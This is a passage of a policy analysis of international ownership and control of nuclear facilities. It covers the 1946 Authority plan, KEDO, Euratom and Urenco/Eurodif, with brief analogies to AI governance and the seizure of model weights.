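| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | Long-range missiles from 1970, early satellites | Agreements with few problems of verification |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | Nuclear and chemical technology | Some agreements, often with intrusive inspection |
| Easy to tell apart | Wide | Warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles | Agreements that use national intelligence or limited inspection |
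| Hard to tell apart | Wide | Cyber weapons, drones, later space technology | Almost no agreements |

A visible difference between military and civilian rockets can replace a legal one, as happened with long-range missiles. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles and asked to inspect both missile and space-launch sites, because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch facilities for missiles and space launches. The Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, it was putting missiles in hardened silos and launching larger space rockets from well-known sites. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed to limit missiles.

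Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock to sabotage it. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in the ban, but the Americans refused. A ban on every craft capable of such an attack would have outlawed much of civilian spaceflight. American officials also feared that inspectors would learn too much about their other satellites.

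Nuclear technology is equally hard to judge by its appearance, but it has few uses, so inspectors who visit a reactor learn little about the rest of a country's armed forces. In 1967, West German officials worried that inspectors would steal nuclear industrial secrets, but they raised no wider security risk. That year, a senior American official said governments could often locate nuclear facilities without inspection but usually could not tell what went on inside them. This supports the consultants' preference for a rule based on whether a plant exists, at least for plants as large as those of the time.

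The comparison is limited because only two cases fall into the easiest group and the researchers had to use judgment to classify each technology. But it suggests why a monopoly was more plausible for atomic energy than it would be for most technologies. Outlawing national reactors in 1946 would have disrupted very little existing industry, whereas outlawing privately owned motor vehicles to make military ones stand out would be unworkable.

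The researchers expect AI to fall into the most difficult group, because military and civilian systems will look alike and both will be widely used. For these technologies, they suggest regulating what states do with a capability instead of whether they possess it. Other states would then see a violation only after the damage had begun, much later than they would see a mine being opened. The researchers' comparison excludes components such as microprocessors, so it gives little direct evidence about a bright line based on computing, such as a limit on the size of a training run.

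## Seizure by a host state and the geographic balance of plants

Even if the Atomic Development Authority had a complete monopoly, each of its plants would stand on some nation's territory, where the host government could send troops to seize it. In their chapter on the Authority's organisation and policies, published by Atomic Archive, Barnard and colleagues admitted that the Authority could not defend its plants against the host's "overwhelming power". They thought a United Nations guard might be desirable but would be "little more than a token".

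### The remedy of 1946

As the consultants saw it, other governments had to trust American intentions or start secret programmes of their own, because Hanford, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos were all in the United States. The consultants thought these governments would feel safer only when the Authority ran similar plants inside their borders too. If one host then seized the plants and stocks on its territory, the others could seize those on theirs, so the first seizure need not put them at a disadvantage. The consultants called this a strategic balance. They thought the charter itself would probably have to include a plan for where to put the Authority's property. This plan would also protect the hosts if the Authority or the United Nations collapsed.

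The plan also included measures to limit what a host could take. The Authority would design its plants to minimize danger and keep its stocks of bomb material as small as economics and engineering allowed. Where it could, it would store material in denatured form or at low concentrations. Denaturing never worked, so the Authority would have had to rely on low concentrations. But a host that seized an enrichment plant along with the stock could use it to raise the concentration.

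The consultants also expected a seizure to give other nations an immediate and obvious warning when a government threw out the Authority's staff. Diversion, by contrast, might go unnoticed for months. After a seizure, the consultants thought, other nations would have "a year or more" to prepare. A host that secretly copied an AI model's weights would give no such warning.

That estimate is the time a host would need to make enough weapons to have an important influence on a war, so it could make its first bomb much sooner. The estimate also assumes that the Authority had kept stocks small and hard to use. A government that had secretly designed a bomb and made its other parts would need less time.

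If one host state seized the plants on its territory, the others would have to seize theirs to match it. Within a year or so, there might be several new nuclear powers. That prospect might well deter a government from seizing any plants. But if deterrence failed, the geographic balance would protect the host states from each other only by leaving the Authority with nothing to control.

### Ownership as a trust

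The UN Atomic Energy Commission developed these ideas in its second report, which it adopted in September 1947. The Soviet Union rejected the report and Poland abstained, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *United Nations Atomic Energy News* (1947).

The majority proposed a trust in which the international agency would hold legal title to the property but would have to use it for the signatory states, on the treaty's terms. Wu explains that the majority wanted to protect the rights of individual nations and prevent the agency from abusing its power.

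The trust would also prevent a host from claiming a plant as its own because it stood on the host's soil. In August 1949 Sir Alexander Cadogan, the British representative, set out the majority's position in a list of principles (United Nations, *International Control of Atomic Energy*, 1949). The agency would hold all dangerous plants and nuclear fuel in trust, and it alone could operate the plants. In matters affecting security, a nation would have no property rights in a plant on its territory and no right to make decisions about it. This would have made a seizure clearly illegal, but no harder physically. One party can easily hold legal title while another has physical possession, as later happened under Euratom.

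The majority left the choice of host countries to the treaty because that choice would determine which states could arm quickly if the system broke down. If the agency's board had been able to move plants, states would have had a strong motive to fight for control of it. Cadogan's list called for quotas, though the agency and each host would agree on the exact site. The consultants had also wanted to let a host choose a site that suited its economy.

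Quotas fixed by treaty can become outdated when alliances and governments change. A treaty signed in 1947 might have given a plant to China, then under a Nationalist government that supported the majority plan. Two years later, the Communists won the civil war. Correcting the quotas would have required a new agreement among governments that trusted each other even less than before.

### One seizure among five hosts

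To illustrate what the balance can do, suppose five countries, A to E, each host 60 kilograms of separated plutonium. A bomb core takes about 6 kilograms, roughly the amount in the Nagasaki bomb, so each country has enough for about ten cores. Country A seizes its stock, and the other hosts respond by seizing theirs.

| Situation | Cores on A's side | Cores on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| All five hosts are independent | 10 | 10 for each host, 40 if all four unite |
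| A and B are allied | 20 | 10 for each host, 30 if all three unite |
| A threatens a country that hosts nothing | 10 | 0, unless another host helps |

When all the hosts are independent, A gains no lead over any of them and is far behind if the others unite. The consultants seem to have had this case in mind. An alliance with B gives A a two-to-one lead over any single opponent, but C, D and E together would still have more. A country without a plant has no protection of its own and must hope that one of the hosts will risk a nuclear war on its behalf.

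The table assumes that the other hosts act at once. If instead every host needs twelve months to turn plutonium into usable weapons, and the other governments spend three months arguing before they act, A would be the only state with bombs for three months. It could use them to threaten the other hosts or destroy their plants.

Smaller stocks would be much less dangerous, but they would not change the ratios. With 12 kilograms in each country, A would have two cores instead of ten, but an alliance with B would still double its side's total. A host would also seize the plants that make more plutonium. One large modern power reactor producing 200 kilograms of plutonium a year could supply about 33 cores annually, if the host can separate the plutonium and its quality is good enough. Over "a year or more", the plants could therefore matter more than the stocks. The Commission was right to want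 both stocks and plants spread among the hosts.

The example also shows why the quotas would have been hard to negotiate. Suppose the treaty had given an equal share to each of the five permanent members of the Security Council. Four of them supported the majority plan, so together they would have had 40 cores against the Soviet Union's 10. After the Chinese civil war, with China on the Soviet side, the split might have been 30 against 20. The Soviet Union could have asked for as much as the other four put together, but it is hard to imagine the United States agreeing to that.

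### A head start for every host

The most serious objection to the balance is that it would bring more countries close to having a bomb. In 1946 only the United States had large atomic plants. The consultants proposed putting similar ones in other countries, where local people would presumably work in them and learn how they ran. A government that might have needed many years to build a bomb from nothing could then have built one in about a year.

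The consultants answered that other countries were likely to build plants anyway, in secret and without any control. The Soviet Union did so and tested a bomb in 1949. A plant under the Authority would therefore have given the Soviet government a fairly small head start, and perhaps none by the time the Authority had built it. The objection is much stronger for a country that had no bomb programme and might never have started one.

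This is a reason to choose only a few hosts, but with five hosts, 46 of the 51 founding members of the United Nations would have had no plant to seize in return. The consultants promised only that "any of the major powers" would have no need to feel insecure. Smaller countries would have had to rely on an ally or on the Security Council, where the Soviet Union wanted to keep the veto. Giving every country a plant would have solved this problem but created dozens of places where a seizure could happen.

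Countries without dangerous plants would also have missed out on the electricity those plants produced. The Authority would have had to choose the plants' locations mainly for strategic reasons, so the power might have gone to countries that already had plenty of coal or oil. The consultants suggested that other nations could bid for the safe, licensed reactors, and expected those with few other sources of power to bid highest. That would have been a sensible way to distribute the reactors, but they depended on denatured fuel.

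### Equal stocks and unequal knowledge

An equal share of plutonium is also worth less to a country that does not know how to use it. If one country can build weapons in three months and the others need twelve, it has a nine-month lead even if they all start on the same day. By 1946 the United States had already built and used atomic bombs. According to an account published by the IAEA, it had both the essential know-how and the only industrial-scale plants.

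Under the American plan, the United States would have handed over its know-how first, then its plants, then its fissile material, and finally its weapons laboratories and finished weapons. This could have taken years, with no geographic balance in the meantime. The Authority's first job would have been to survey the world's uranium, so its foreign staff would have entered the Soviet Union long before the Americans gave up their last bomb.

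Each side saw danger in the other's timetable. According to the United Nations record of the 1949 talks, the American representative, John Hickerson, said that his government would keep its weapons until a control system ensured that no nation could make them with any degree of impunity. The Soviet representative, Semyon Tsarapkin, wanted all atomic weapons destroyed within three months of a ban taking effect. But this would not have produced a balance either, because American scientists would still have known how to build new ones.

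The Authority could have fully answered the complaint about unequal knowledge only by sharing that knowledge, which would also have increased the head start any host could gain from a seizure. Cadogan's list included the general principle that scientific and technical information on atomic energy should not be secret, and the consultants wanted the Authority to recruit its staff from many countries. Over time, both measures would have made the hosts more equal by spreading knowledge among them.

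### The KEDO site in North Korea

No government ever tested this plan, because the Authority never existed. But an international organisation once had to abandon a nuclear site to its host. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its nuclear programme and shut down its existing facilities. In return, the United States, South Korea and Japan were to build it two light-water reactors, the most common type of power reactor. The Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) took on the work and chose a site at Kumho on the north-east coast. Each reactor was to produce 1,000 megawatts, according to CSIS's *Sharp Focus*.

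KEDO hired KEPCO, South Korea's state-owned electricity company, to do the work. The preliminary contract alone was worth more than $93 million, according to KEDO's *Light Water Reactor Project*. 38 North's *KEDO* (2021), an account by someone who left on the last ship, describes hundreds of acres of construction, with a driving range and two churches.

KEDO suspended construction on 1 December 2003 but kept a small staff to preserve the site. Two years later, as KEDO prepared to leave, it and North Korea disagreed about who owned the site and its contents. NTI's *Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO)* reports that KEDO considered everything at the site its lawful property. It wanted to take its equipment home and be compensated for its investment. North Korea said it would take ownership of the site and everything on it once KEDO had gone. They never reached an agreement,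 and the last workers left by ferry on 8 January 2006.

KEDO's board ended the project on 31 May 2006, saying North Korea had persistently failed to take the steps required by KEDO's supply agreement. The reactors were 34.5 per cent complete, according to NTI's *Geumho-Jigu Light Water Reactor Site*. What happened to the equipment depended on where it was. KEPCO received the reactor equipment and parts stored in South Korea, the United States, Japan and France. In exchange, South Korea agreed to pay the costs of winding up the project, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Allies End North Korea Reactor Project*.

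North Korea was left with the unfinished buildings and whatever KEDO had not removed. The Arms Control Association said it was unclear what had happened to the vehicles and construction equipment there. North Korea seems to have gained little from the site itself, which CSIS found still abandoned in satellite images from April 2021.

KEDO could do little except demand that North Korea compensate it for its losses. It still exists to settle its remaining financial and legal obligations, and Asia Business Daily's *North Korea Nuclear Development Halts "Inter-Korean Light Water Reactor" Project* reports that it has been sending North Korea notices about the debt. The South Korean government, one of the main funders, cannot demand repayment itself because the claim belongs to KEDO. International ownership therefore gave the owners a legal claim but no practical way to enforce it.

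The case provides little evidence about strategic balance. KEDO was building reactors to hand over to North Korea, whereas the Authority would have kept its plants. The site was also unfinished, so its loss did not give North Korea a working reactor or any plutonium, and no other country had to respond. The case does support the consultants' view that an owner cannot rely on legal title against a determined host.

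KEDO kept control of the reactor equipment because it had not yet shipped it to North Korea. The Authority could have kept some similar control by storing spare parts and fresh fuel abroad, which would have made a seized plant harder to keep running. But a working reactor makes its plutonium on site, so the Authority would have had to keep removing used fuel to limit what a host could take.

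## Euratom: legal ownership of fissile material without possession

Euratom has owned plutonium and enriched uranium since 1958 while leaving nearly all of it in the hands of governments and companies. Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands founded it by signing a treaty in Rome on 25 March 1957. Euratom is probably the closest governments have come to the ownership of nuclear fuel that the UN majority proposed in 1947, so it is a useful test of what legal title can do by itself. The test was easier than the one the 1946 plan would have faced, because the six founders were on good terms.

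### What the Community owns

EUR-Lex's *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) separates ownership of special fissile material from the right to use it. Article 86 makes the material "the property of the Community" whenever a member state, person or company produces or imports it, as long as it is subject to the treaty's safeguards. Article 87 gives anyone who has properly come into possession of the material an "unlimited right of use and consumption", subject to the treaty's rules on safeguards, supply, and health and safety.

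Under these articles, the Community does not own natural uranium, thorium, reactors or enrichment plants. National law determines who owns them. The Community also has no monopoly over any stage of production, so governments and companies, and later the jointly owned enrichment firm Urenco, could lawfully run the plants that Barnard and colleagues had wanted to remove from national control.

The Community's ownership also has almost no financial effect. Suppose a power company imports enriched uranium worth €30 million. The Euratom Supply Agency, which the treaty created to manage nuclear supplies, records in a special account that the Community owes the company €30 million for acquiring the material. It also records that the company owes the Community €30 million for keeping it, so the two entries cancel out. The company keeps any gain and bears any loss if the price of uranium later changes.

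### The Supply Agency's monopoly

Article 52 gives the Agency the exclusive right to conclude contracts for the supply of ores, natural uranium, thorium and special fissile material from inside or outside the Community. It also gives the Agency a right of option, meaning first refusal on what producers in the member states make. Under Article 57, the Agency can use the option to acquire full ownership of ore or natural uranium. For special fissile material, which the Community already owns, the option covers only the right to use and consume it, which the Agency must obtain by contract.

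The treaty also settles how material is allocated and priced, which the consultants of 1946 left open. Users tell the Agency how much material they need, what they want it for and what they will pay, and producers tell it what they can offer. If there is not enough, the Agency divides the supply in proportion to the orders. Supply and demand determine prices unless the Council, which represents the member governments, unanimously fixes them.

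This leaves the Agency much less discretion than the Atomic Development Authority would have had. It must meet every order unless a legal or practical obstacle prevents it. It may not treat users differently because of how they plan to use the material, unless that use is unlawful or breaks a condition set by a foreign supplier. So the Agency could not refuse to supply a government merely because it suspected the government wanted a bomb.

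### Inspectors and the military exemption

The safeguards chapter gives the Commission, Euratom's executive, much more power. Operators must describe their plants to it and keep records of their material. Under Article 81, its inspectors have access at all times to the places, data and people they need to check. A government may send officials with the inspectors, but they may not delay the work.

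If anyone opposes an inspection, the Commission asks the President of the European Court of Justice for an order, and the President must decide within three days. If waiting would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek approval afterwards. The national authorities then have to let the inspectors in. Barnard and colleagues had only suggested that their Authority might take its suspicions to an international court. Euratom's founders accepted a binding version of this idea, but it still relies on the host government to obey.

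The Commission can punish a company with a warning, the loss of financial or technical help, outside administration for up to four months, or the withdrawal of nuclear material. Article 80 also lets the Commission require a company to deposit surplus special fissile material with the Agency or in a store that the Commission can supervise. This is the closest the treaty comes to giving the owner possession. But it applies only to material that is neither in use nor ready for use, and the Commission must return it as soon as the depositor asks.

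The safeguards do not forbid nuclear weapons. Article 77 requires the Commission to make sure that users do not divert material from the use they declared, so a government that declares a military use is not diverting anything. Article 84 exempts defence material from safeguards during special processing for military purposes, and afterwards while it is in a military establishment under an operational plan. France tested its first atomic bomb in February 1960 as a member of Euratom.

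The exemption also limits ownership, because Article 86 covers only material subject to safeguards. On the natural reading, the Community's title ends when a government starts turning plutonium into a weapon, so the founders gave up ownership at the point where it was most important to the 1946 plan.

### One batch of fuel

Suppose a Dutch power company buys 10 tonnes of uranium enriched to 4 per cent from an American supplier. A German factory makes it into fuel, and a French company later reprocesses it.

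| Stage | Who owns the material | Who holds it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before import | The American supplier | The American supplier | The Dutch company agrees the terms, and the Agency concludes the contract. |
| Making the fuel | The Community | The German factory | The Dutch company, through its contract with the factory. |
| In the reactor | The Community | The Dutch company | The Dutch company decides how to run the reactor and when to remove the fuel. |
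| Reprocessing | The Community | The French company | The Dutch company orders the work, using a technique that the Commission has approved. |
| Storing the plutonium | The Community | The French company | The Dutch company plans its use, but the Commission can order the deposit of any surplus. |

The Community becomes the owner when the uranium arrives, without paying for it or moving it. It also owns the plutonium that forms in the reactor, perhaps 100 kilograms after several years. The remaining uranium usually still contains slightly more uranium-235 than natural uranium, so it counts as enriched and the Community still owns it. If the uranium-235 content fell below the natural level, the uranium would no longer be special fissile material, and its ownership would depend on national law.

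Throughout, the Commission's inspectors can check the records and the material, and they must enforce any promises the Community has made to the supplier's government. If the United States had supplied the uranium on a promise of peaceful use only, that promise would prevent anyone from lawfully using it in a weapon, whether or not the Community owned it.

Article 75 exempts uranium from Community ownership if, for example, a Brazilian company sends it to Germany for processing and then takes it back. The Court of Justice ruled on 12 September 2006 that enrichment counts as processing for this purpose (Times Higher Education, *Uranium enrichment comes within "processing" under Euratom Treaty*, 2006). A plant in the Community can therefore enrich uranium for a foreign customer without the Community owning it.

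### Why the founders chose ownership

In 1957 Euratom's founders expected nuclear fuel to be scarce. Brush's 1973 legal study *Permanence of Powers* describes equal access to nuclear material as the principle behind the Agency's monopoly. A country with little uranium and no enrichment plant had good reason to want a common buyer, because it might otherwise have to compete with France or West Germany for supplies. But this concern about supply explains the contracting monopoly better than it explains ownership.

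Euratom's founders closely followed an American model in separating public title from private use. As Brush notes, the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gave the federal government title to all special nuclear material but let private companies make supply contracts with one another.

The United States also had influence because it was the most likely supplier of enriched uranium. Before the founders signed the treaty, it had made clear that it would be more generous to a community with strong common control than to six separate governments. Public ownership was one way to show that the control was serious. West German ministers and industrialists disliked public ownership, but the unlimited right of use gave them most of what they wanted. It is unclear how much the American government cared about title itself, as opposed to reliable inspection.

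In 1964, Congress ended compulsory government ownership of fissile material in the United States and let private companies own it under federal licences, while Euratom kept its ownership clause. The American government still decided who could have plutonium and on what conditions.

### French resistance to the Agency

The expected shortage of nuclear material never came. Brush reports that supply proved vastly larger than the founders had anticipated, and that after some years users inside the Community were free to contract directly with each other. The Agency's 1960 rules had already introduced simplified procedures that let a user and a producer negotiate a contract themselves, and the Agency extended these procedures in 1975. It still had a formal role in concluding contracts, but much of its work was checking and signing deals that others had made.

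France then stopped using the Agency for some purchases. Under Article 76 of the treaty, the Council "may confirm" the supply rules after seven years and should otherwise adopt new ones. The Commission proposed changes in November 1964, but the Council did nothing. The French government concluded that the rules had lapsed on 31 December 1964, and its atomic energy commission began signing contracts without the Agency.

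The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of 14. 12. 1971 — Case 7/71* (1971) lists these deals. The French commission had bought 3,555 kilograms of slightly enriched uranium from the Kahl centre in West Germany, an unspecified amount of plutonium from Canada, and 116 kilograms of plutonium from Italy's state electricity company. The Italian plutonium would have been enough for 19 bomb cores of about 6 kilograms each, if its quality was good enough. The French commission had also supplied about 2,000 kilograms of enriched uranium to its Italian counterpart.

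France admitted making the contracts without the Agency. It argued that the Council's failure to act had left member states without a clear obligation, and that breaking the rules had made no practical difference because the other members had applied them only as a formality. The Commission replied that the old rules stayed in force provisionally. It pointed out that the Council could confirm them by a simple majority but needed unanimity to adopt new ones, a difference that made sense only if the old rules still existed.

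The Court ruled against France on 14 December 1971. It held that the member states had transferred real powers to a permanent Community and could take them back only if the treaty expressly allowed it. The supply rules therefore remained in force until the Council replaced them. Brush thought the judgment important because it protected even a minor Community body from a government that wanted to ignore it.

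The judgment is much weaker evidence of control. The Commission first wrote to the French atomic energy commission about the contracts in April 1969 and got a ruling more than two and a half years later, after the French had already made the purchases. The dispute also concerned only the supply chapter. The ownership chapter was in force throughout, so on the treaty's terms the Community owned the Italian plutonium while its Agency knew nothing about the sale.

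France had broken a clear rule, but the breach revealed almost nothing about its military plans, because France already had nuclear weapons and had openly explained why it thought the Agency's powers had expired.

### Who guards the material

Ownership did not make the Community responsible for guarding the material it owned either. On 14 November 1978, the Court ruled on a proposed international convention on protecting nuclear material from theft and sabotage. Tony Benn, the British energy secretary, told Parliament that member states could not join the convention unless the Community joined too. According to Hansard's *Euratom Treaty*, the MP Frank Hooley feared that the ruling would transfer control over the policing of nuclear sites from London to Brussels.

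Benn said in a written answer (Hansard, 1979) that the British government had a clear responsibility to protect nuclear material in the United Kingdom. The Community had gained a say in an international agreement, but national authorities still provided the guards. Any government that wanted to seize Community plutonium would therefore already have controlled its guards.

The Court later ruled, in 2005, that military installations fall outside the treaty, according to InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental law. The Commission had complained that Britain breached Article 37, which requires member states to report plans for disposing of radioactive waste, by not telling it about plans to decommission a military reactor in London. The ruling limited Euratom's powers more than Article 84, which exempts certain military material from safeguards, because it covered whole installations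 and applied even to waste and public health.

### What happened when Britain left

Britain joined Euratom in 1973, when it already had nuclear weapons. The Euratom treaty has no end date, but its Article 106a applies the European Union's withdrawal procedure to Euratom. Britain used that procedure to leave both organisations on 31 January 2020, and Euratom law continued to apply there during a transition period until 31 December 2020.

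Under the withdrawal agreement, the Community ceased to own the special fissile material in Britain at the end of the transition period, and title passed to whoever held the right of use and consumption. Where that holder was in a remaining member state, the Commission kept certain powers over the material, including the power to require its deposit.

Britain then held about 140 tonnes of separated civil plutonium, the largest such stock in the world, and none of it had to be moved when the owner changed. At 6 kilograms per core, that is enough for more than 20,000 bombs, though the same caveat about quality applies.

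Replacing Euratom's practical functions, the inspections and supply agreements, took much more work than replacing the ownership clause, which officials could do by naming a new owner. Britain passed a new safeguards law, expanded its own nuclear regulator's inspectorate and made new agreements with the IAEA. It also negotiated cooperation agreements with the United States, Canada and Australia so that trade in nuclear material and equipment could continue.

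### What the Agency does now

In a June 2025 presentation, Michael Hübel, director-general of the Euratom Supply Agency, listed the Agency's main roles as holding the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts and the option on Community production, diversifying supplies, acknowledging service contracts and monitoring the market (Hübel, 2025). He did not list looking after the Community's property. The Agency also runs an observatory that helps to prevent shortages of radioactive materials for medicine.

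The Agency now focuses mostly on the security of fuel supplies, especially dependence on Russia. World Nuclear News' *US, EU bodies report on nuclear fuel market situation* summarises the Agency's latest annual report, which covers 2025 and came out in July 2026. In 2025 the European Union imported all its fresh uranium, and Canada and Kazakhstan were the largest suppliers. Russia supplied 2,346 tonnes, or about 16 per cent. By the end of the year, every EU operator of Russian-designed VVER reactors had signed a contract for fuel from a non-Russian supplier.

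The EU also depends on Russia for enrichment. According to S&P Global, the Agency's figures show that Russia supplied 22.6 per cent of enrichment for EU customers in 2025, down from 23.6 per cent in 2024. But the amount of Russian enrichment rose by about 12 per cent because total deliveries grew. The Agency acknowledges contracts for enrichment services but does not conclude them itself, because the treaty largely exempts processing from its monopoly.

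The Community becomes the owner of Russian enriched uranium when it enters the EU, just as it does with American uranium. But this ownership does not guarantee future deliveries. The Agency can reduce dependence on Russian supply only by influencing contracts and encouraging companies to find other suppliers.

### What title added

The treaty allows a fairly direct comparison between owned and unowned material, because the Community owns enriched uranium but not natural uranium, while the Agency and the inspectors deal with both. The Agency can conclude contracts for natural uranium and exercise an option on it, inspectors can check the stocks, and the Commission can withdraw the material from a company that breaks the rules. The Commission has a few extra powers over special fissile material, such as ordering the deposit of a surplus. But governments routinely put conditions on private property,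 and the American licensing system and the British withdrawal agreement both show that a public body can control fissile material it does not own.

Euratom relied on safeguards for one of the aims of 1946, detecting diversion. Its founders meant the contracting monopoly to deal with competition for uranium, but abundant supplies probably did more to prevent a scramble, since none followed when France ignored the Agency. Euratom never sought a monopoly over dangerous plants, which would have made any national plant a warning signal. It also gained little of the practical knowledge that Barnard and colleagues expected an international operator to acquire, because others ran the enrichment and reprocessing plants.

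Ownership gave the Community a clear legal claim to civil plutonium on a member's territory. It may also have made the arrangement more acceptable politically, since the Community owned French and West German civil material on the same terms. This equal treatment could have mattered in 1957, twelve years after the war, but its effect is hard to separate from the reassurance that common inspection provided.

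A supporter of ownership could fairly reply that Euratom never used the powers it had. Article 62 allowed the Agency to exercise its option on special fissile material and store it, although producers could keep what they needed. If the member states had provided money and storage sites, the Agency could have taken charge of much of the surplus plutonium, which would have made it harder for a company to divert. This would have done much less to stop a host government from seizing the plutonium unless the Agency had also spread its storage sites among several countries, as the consultants had proposed for their Authority.

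## Urenco and Eurodif: jointly owned enrichment plants

Euratom owned enriched uranium but left the enrichment plants to others. In the early 1970s, two groups of European countries began to share ownership of enrichment plants. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up Urenco, which enriches uranium with centrifuges. France set up Eurodif, which had one large diffusion plant in France and sold shares in it to Belgium, Italy, Spain and Iran. Neither group had a monopoly, so other governments could lawfully build their own plants.

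Neither group was mainly trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, according to the IAEA expert group report *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005). The Urenco countries wanted cheaper enrichment than any of them could manage alone, although they also thought joint political control would help keep the technology from spreading.

### The Treaty of Almelo

The three governments signed their treaty at Almelo in the Netherlands on 4 March 1970. The treaty, published in the UK government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), gives each country the right to an equal share in the joint companies that build and run the plants. The British and Dutch states each own a third of Urenco today, and two German electricity companies, E.ON and RWE, own the rest.

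Managers run the business, while a Joint Committee with one member from each government makes the political decisions. It decides where to put major plants, whether to export equipment or know-how, and how to apply safeguards and secrecy rules. It can also give the companies binding orders. All its decisions, including any on a sale of shares, must be unanimous (Carnegie Endowment 2013), so each government has a veto.

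In the treaty, the governments promise to ensure that nothing from the collaboration helps any state that had not exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 to acquire one, and that the joint companies do not make weapons-grade uranium for bombs. After the first ten years, any partner can leave on one year's notice, but the promises, safeguards and secrecy rules stay in force until the partners agree on replacements.

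### Three plants and a division of labour

Urenco has a plant in each founding country, at Capenhurst in Britain, Almelo in the Netherlands and Gronau in Germany. Building an enrichment plant in West Germany was politically sensitive in the early 1970s, so the partners put the first German-owned capacity in the Netherlands, with an international staff.

The partners found it hard to share equally. In 1974 they let each country keep developing its own centrifuge, because none wanted to write off what it had spent. They also disagreed about when to build new plants, and equal investment gave way to plants that were two-thirds, and later 90 per cent, nationally owned. For years Urenco was in effect three national companies, each able to make centrifuges and run a plant without the others.

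Urenco reorganised in 1993, putting plant design in Britain, centrifuge manufacture in the Netherlands, and research in Germany. The IAEA group thought a country that left Urenco could keep running its existing plant but would struggle to make centrifuges for a new one.

That is fairly weak protection against seizure, because an existing plant can do enough enrichment work for a simple bomb every day. In 2005 the three plants had a combined capacity of about 6 million separative work units (a measure of enrichment effort) a year. A plant with a third of that capacity does about 5,500 units a day. By the standard formula, making 25 kilograms of 90 per cent enriched uranium, about enough for a simple bomb, takes some 4,800 units if the plant starts with natural uranium and leaves 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in its waste. A host would need time to rearrange centrifuges connected for low enrichment,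 but it would not need any new ones.

### Keeping the centrifuge secret

An ordinary customer sends uranium to Urenco and gets it back enriched, without seeing a centrifuge. Urenco also runs a whole plant in the United States this way, an approach often called a black box. Nephew and Clawson (2025), in *An “Enrichment Consortium” Is No Panacea for the Iran Nuclear Dilemma*, note that Americans there have no access to the technology. The three governments concluded a separate treaty with the United States before Urenco could send classified information for the plant.

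When France needed centrifuges to replace the Eurodif plant, the French nuclear company Areva, now Orano, bought half of the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which supplies Urenco's centrifuges. The 2005 Treaty of Cardiff brought France under similar rules on secrecy and peaceful use.

### The Khan theft

By then the most important secrets had been out for thirty years. In May 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined FDO, an Amsterdam laboratory that was a subcontractor to Urenco's Dutch partner. He visited the Almelo plant within a week of starting work, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). Security there was poor. The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how* describes a snack shop in the centrifuge building and a steady flow of workers without full clearance.

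In 1975 Khan took centrifuge blueprints to Pakistan, along with contact details for nearly a hundred companies, according to EFSAS (2021), a think tank on South Asia. The contacts may have been as useful as the drawings, because they let Pakistan buy parts it could not yet make. A US diplomatic cable in the National Security Archive relays a Dutch student's claim that a firm in Tilburg supplied 6,200 steel tubes for Pakistan's centrifuges in 1976 without an export licence.

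In January 2005 the Dutch radio programme Argos disputed the long-held assumption that Khan had stolen only outdated designs. Its announcement, reproduced in Kernenergie in Nederland (2005), quoted a finding that Khan had been able to gather everything FDO knew about centrifuges, and said that the Dutch government had kept this from parliament since 1979. An Amsterdam court convicted Khan of espionage in his absence in 1983, but he won his appeal because of a formal error, according to NL Times.

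Pakistan used centrifuges to make weapons-grade uranium and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network of suppliers also began selling centrifuge technology. The Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets* reports that the IAEA uncovered an enrichment programme in Iran based on Urenco's designs. Diplomats told the newspaper that equipment in Libya was clearly based on designs by Urenco's Dutch unit and its German affiliate.

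The three governments had promised at Almelo to prevent this. Joint ownership probably made the theft worse, because a man working for a Dutch subcontractor seems to have taken German technology too. But it did not cause the theft, since a purely Dutch programme would also have had secrets and subcontractors.

The 1946 plan would have had the same weakness, because an Atomic Development Authority that owned and ran every enrichment plant in the world would still have employed engineers who could leave with what they knew.

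### A British military plant

Urenco's partners also have some freedom to use the technology for military purposes. On 29 June 2026 the company announced that the British government had formally asked it to help re-establish a supply of reactor fuel for defence. British submarines run on weapons-grade uranium, and Britain has relied on the United States for it since ending its own production in 1962.

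The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026) explains why the treaties would not prevent this. The Treaty of Almelo forbids the joint companies from making weapons-grade uranium for bombs, but does not mention submarine fuel. It also forbids the partners from using centrifuges commercially outside Urenco, but a government plant that makes naval fuel is not commercial. The Panel thought a separate British plant with ETC centrifuges would be the most practical option.

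The other governments could try to block the supply of centrifuges by instructing their representatives in ETC's corporate bodies. The Dutch government seems unlikely to do so. Its foreign minister told parliament that when Urenco began, Britain had reserved the right to use the technology for defence, and that Urenco was obliged to cooperate. Germany had taken no public position when the Panel wrote. The partners have a veto, but may not want to use it against an ally.

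### Eurodif and the Iranian share

France founded Eurodif with its partners in 1973 but kept the technology to itself. It hosted and operated the plant, and it alone knew how to make the porous barriers. The other shareholders helped pay for the plant and were entitled to part of its output. According to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*, French law alone governed how Eurodif ran, so the shareholders had nothing like Urenco's Joint Committee.

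Iran acquired its 10 per cent share from Sweden and held it indirectly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif* quotes a report that Iran owned 40 per cent of a company called Sofidif, which owned 25 per cent of Eurodif. In 1974 the Shah also lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion to build the plant, and in 1977 Iran paid $180 million for future enrichment. In return, Iran could buy a tenth of the output. The plant later produced about 8 million separative work units a year, so Iran's tenth would have been 800,000, enough for six or seven large reactors at roughly 120,000 each.

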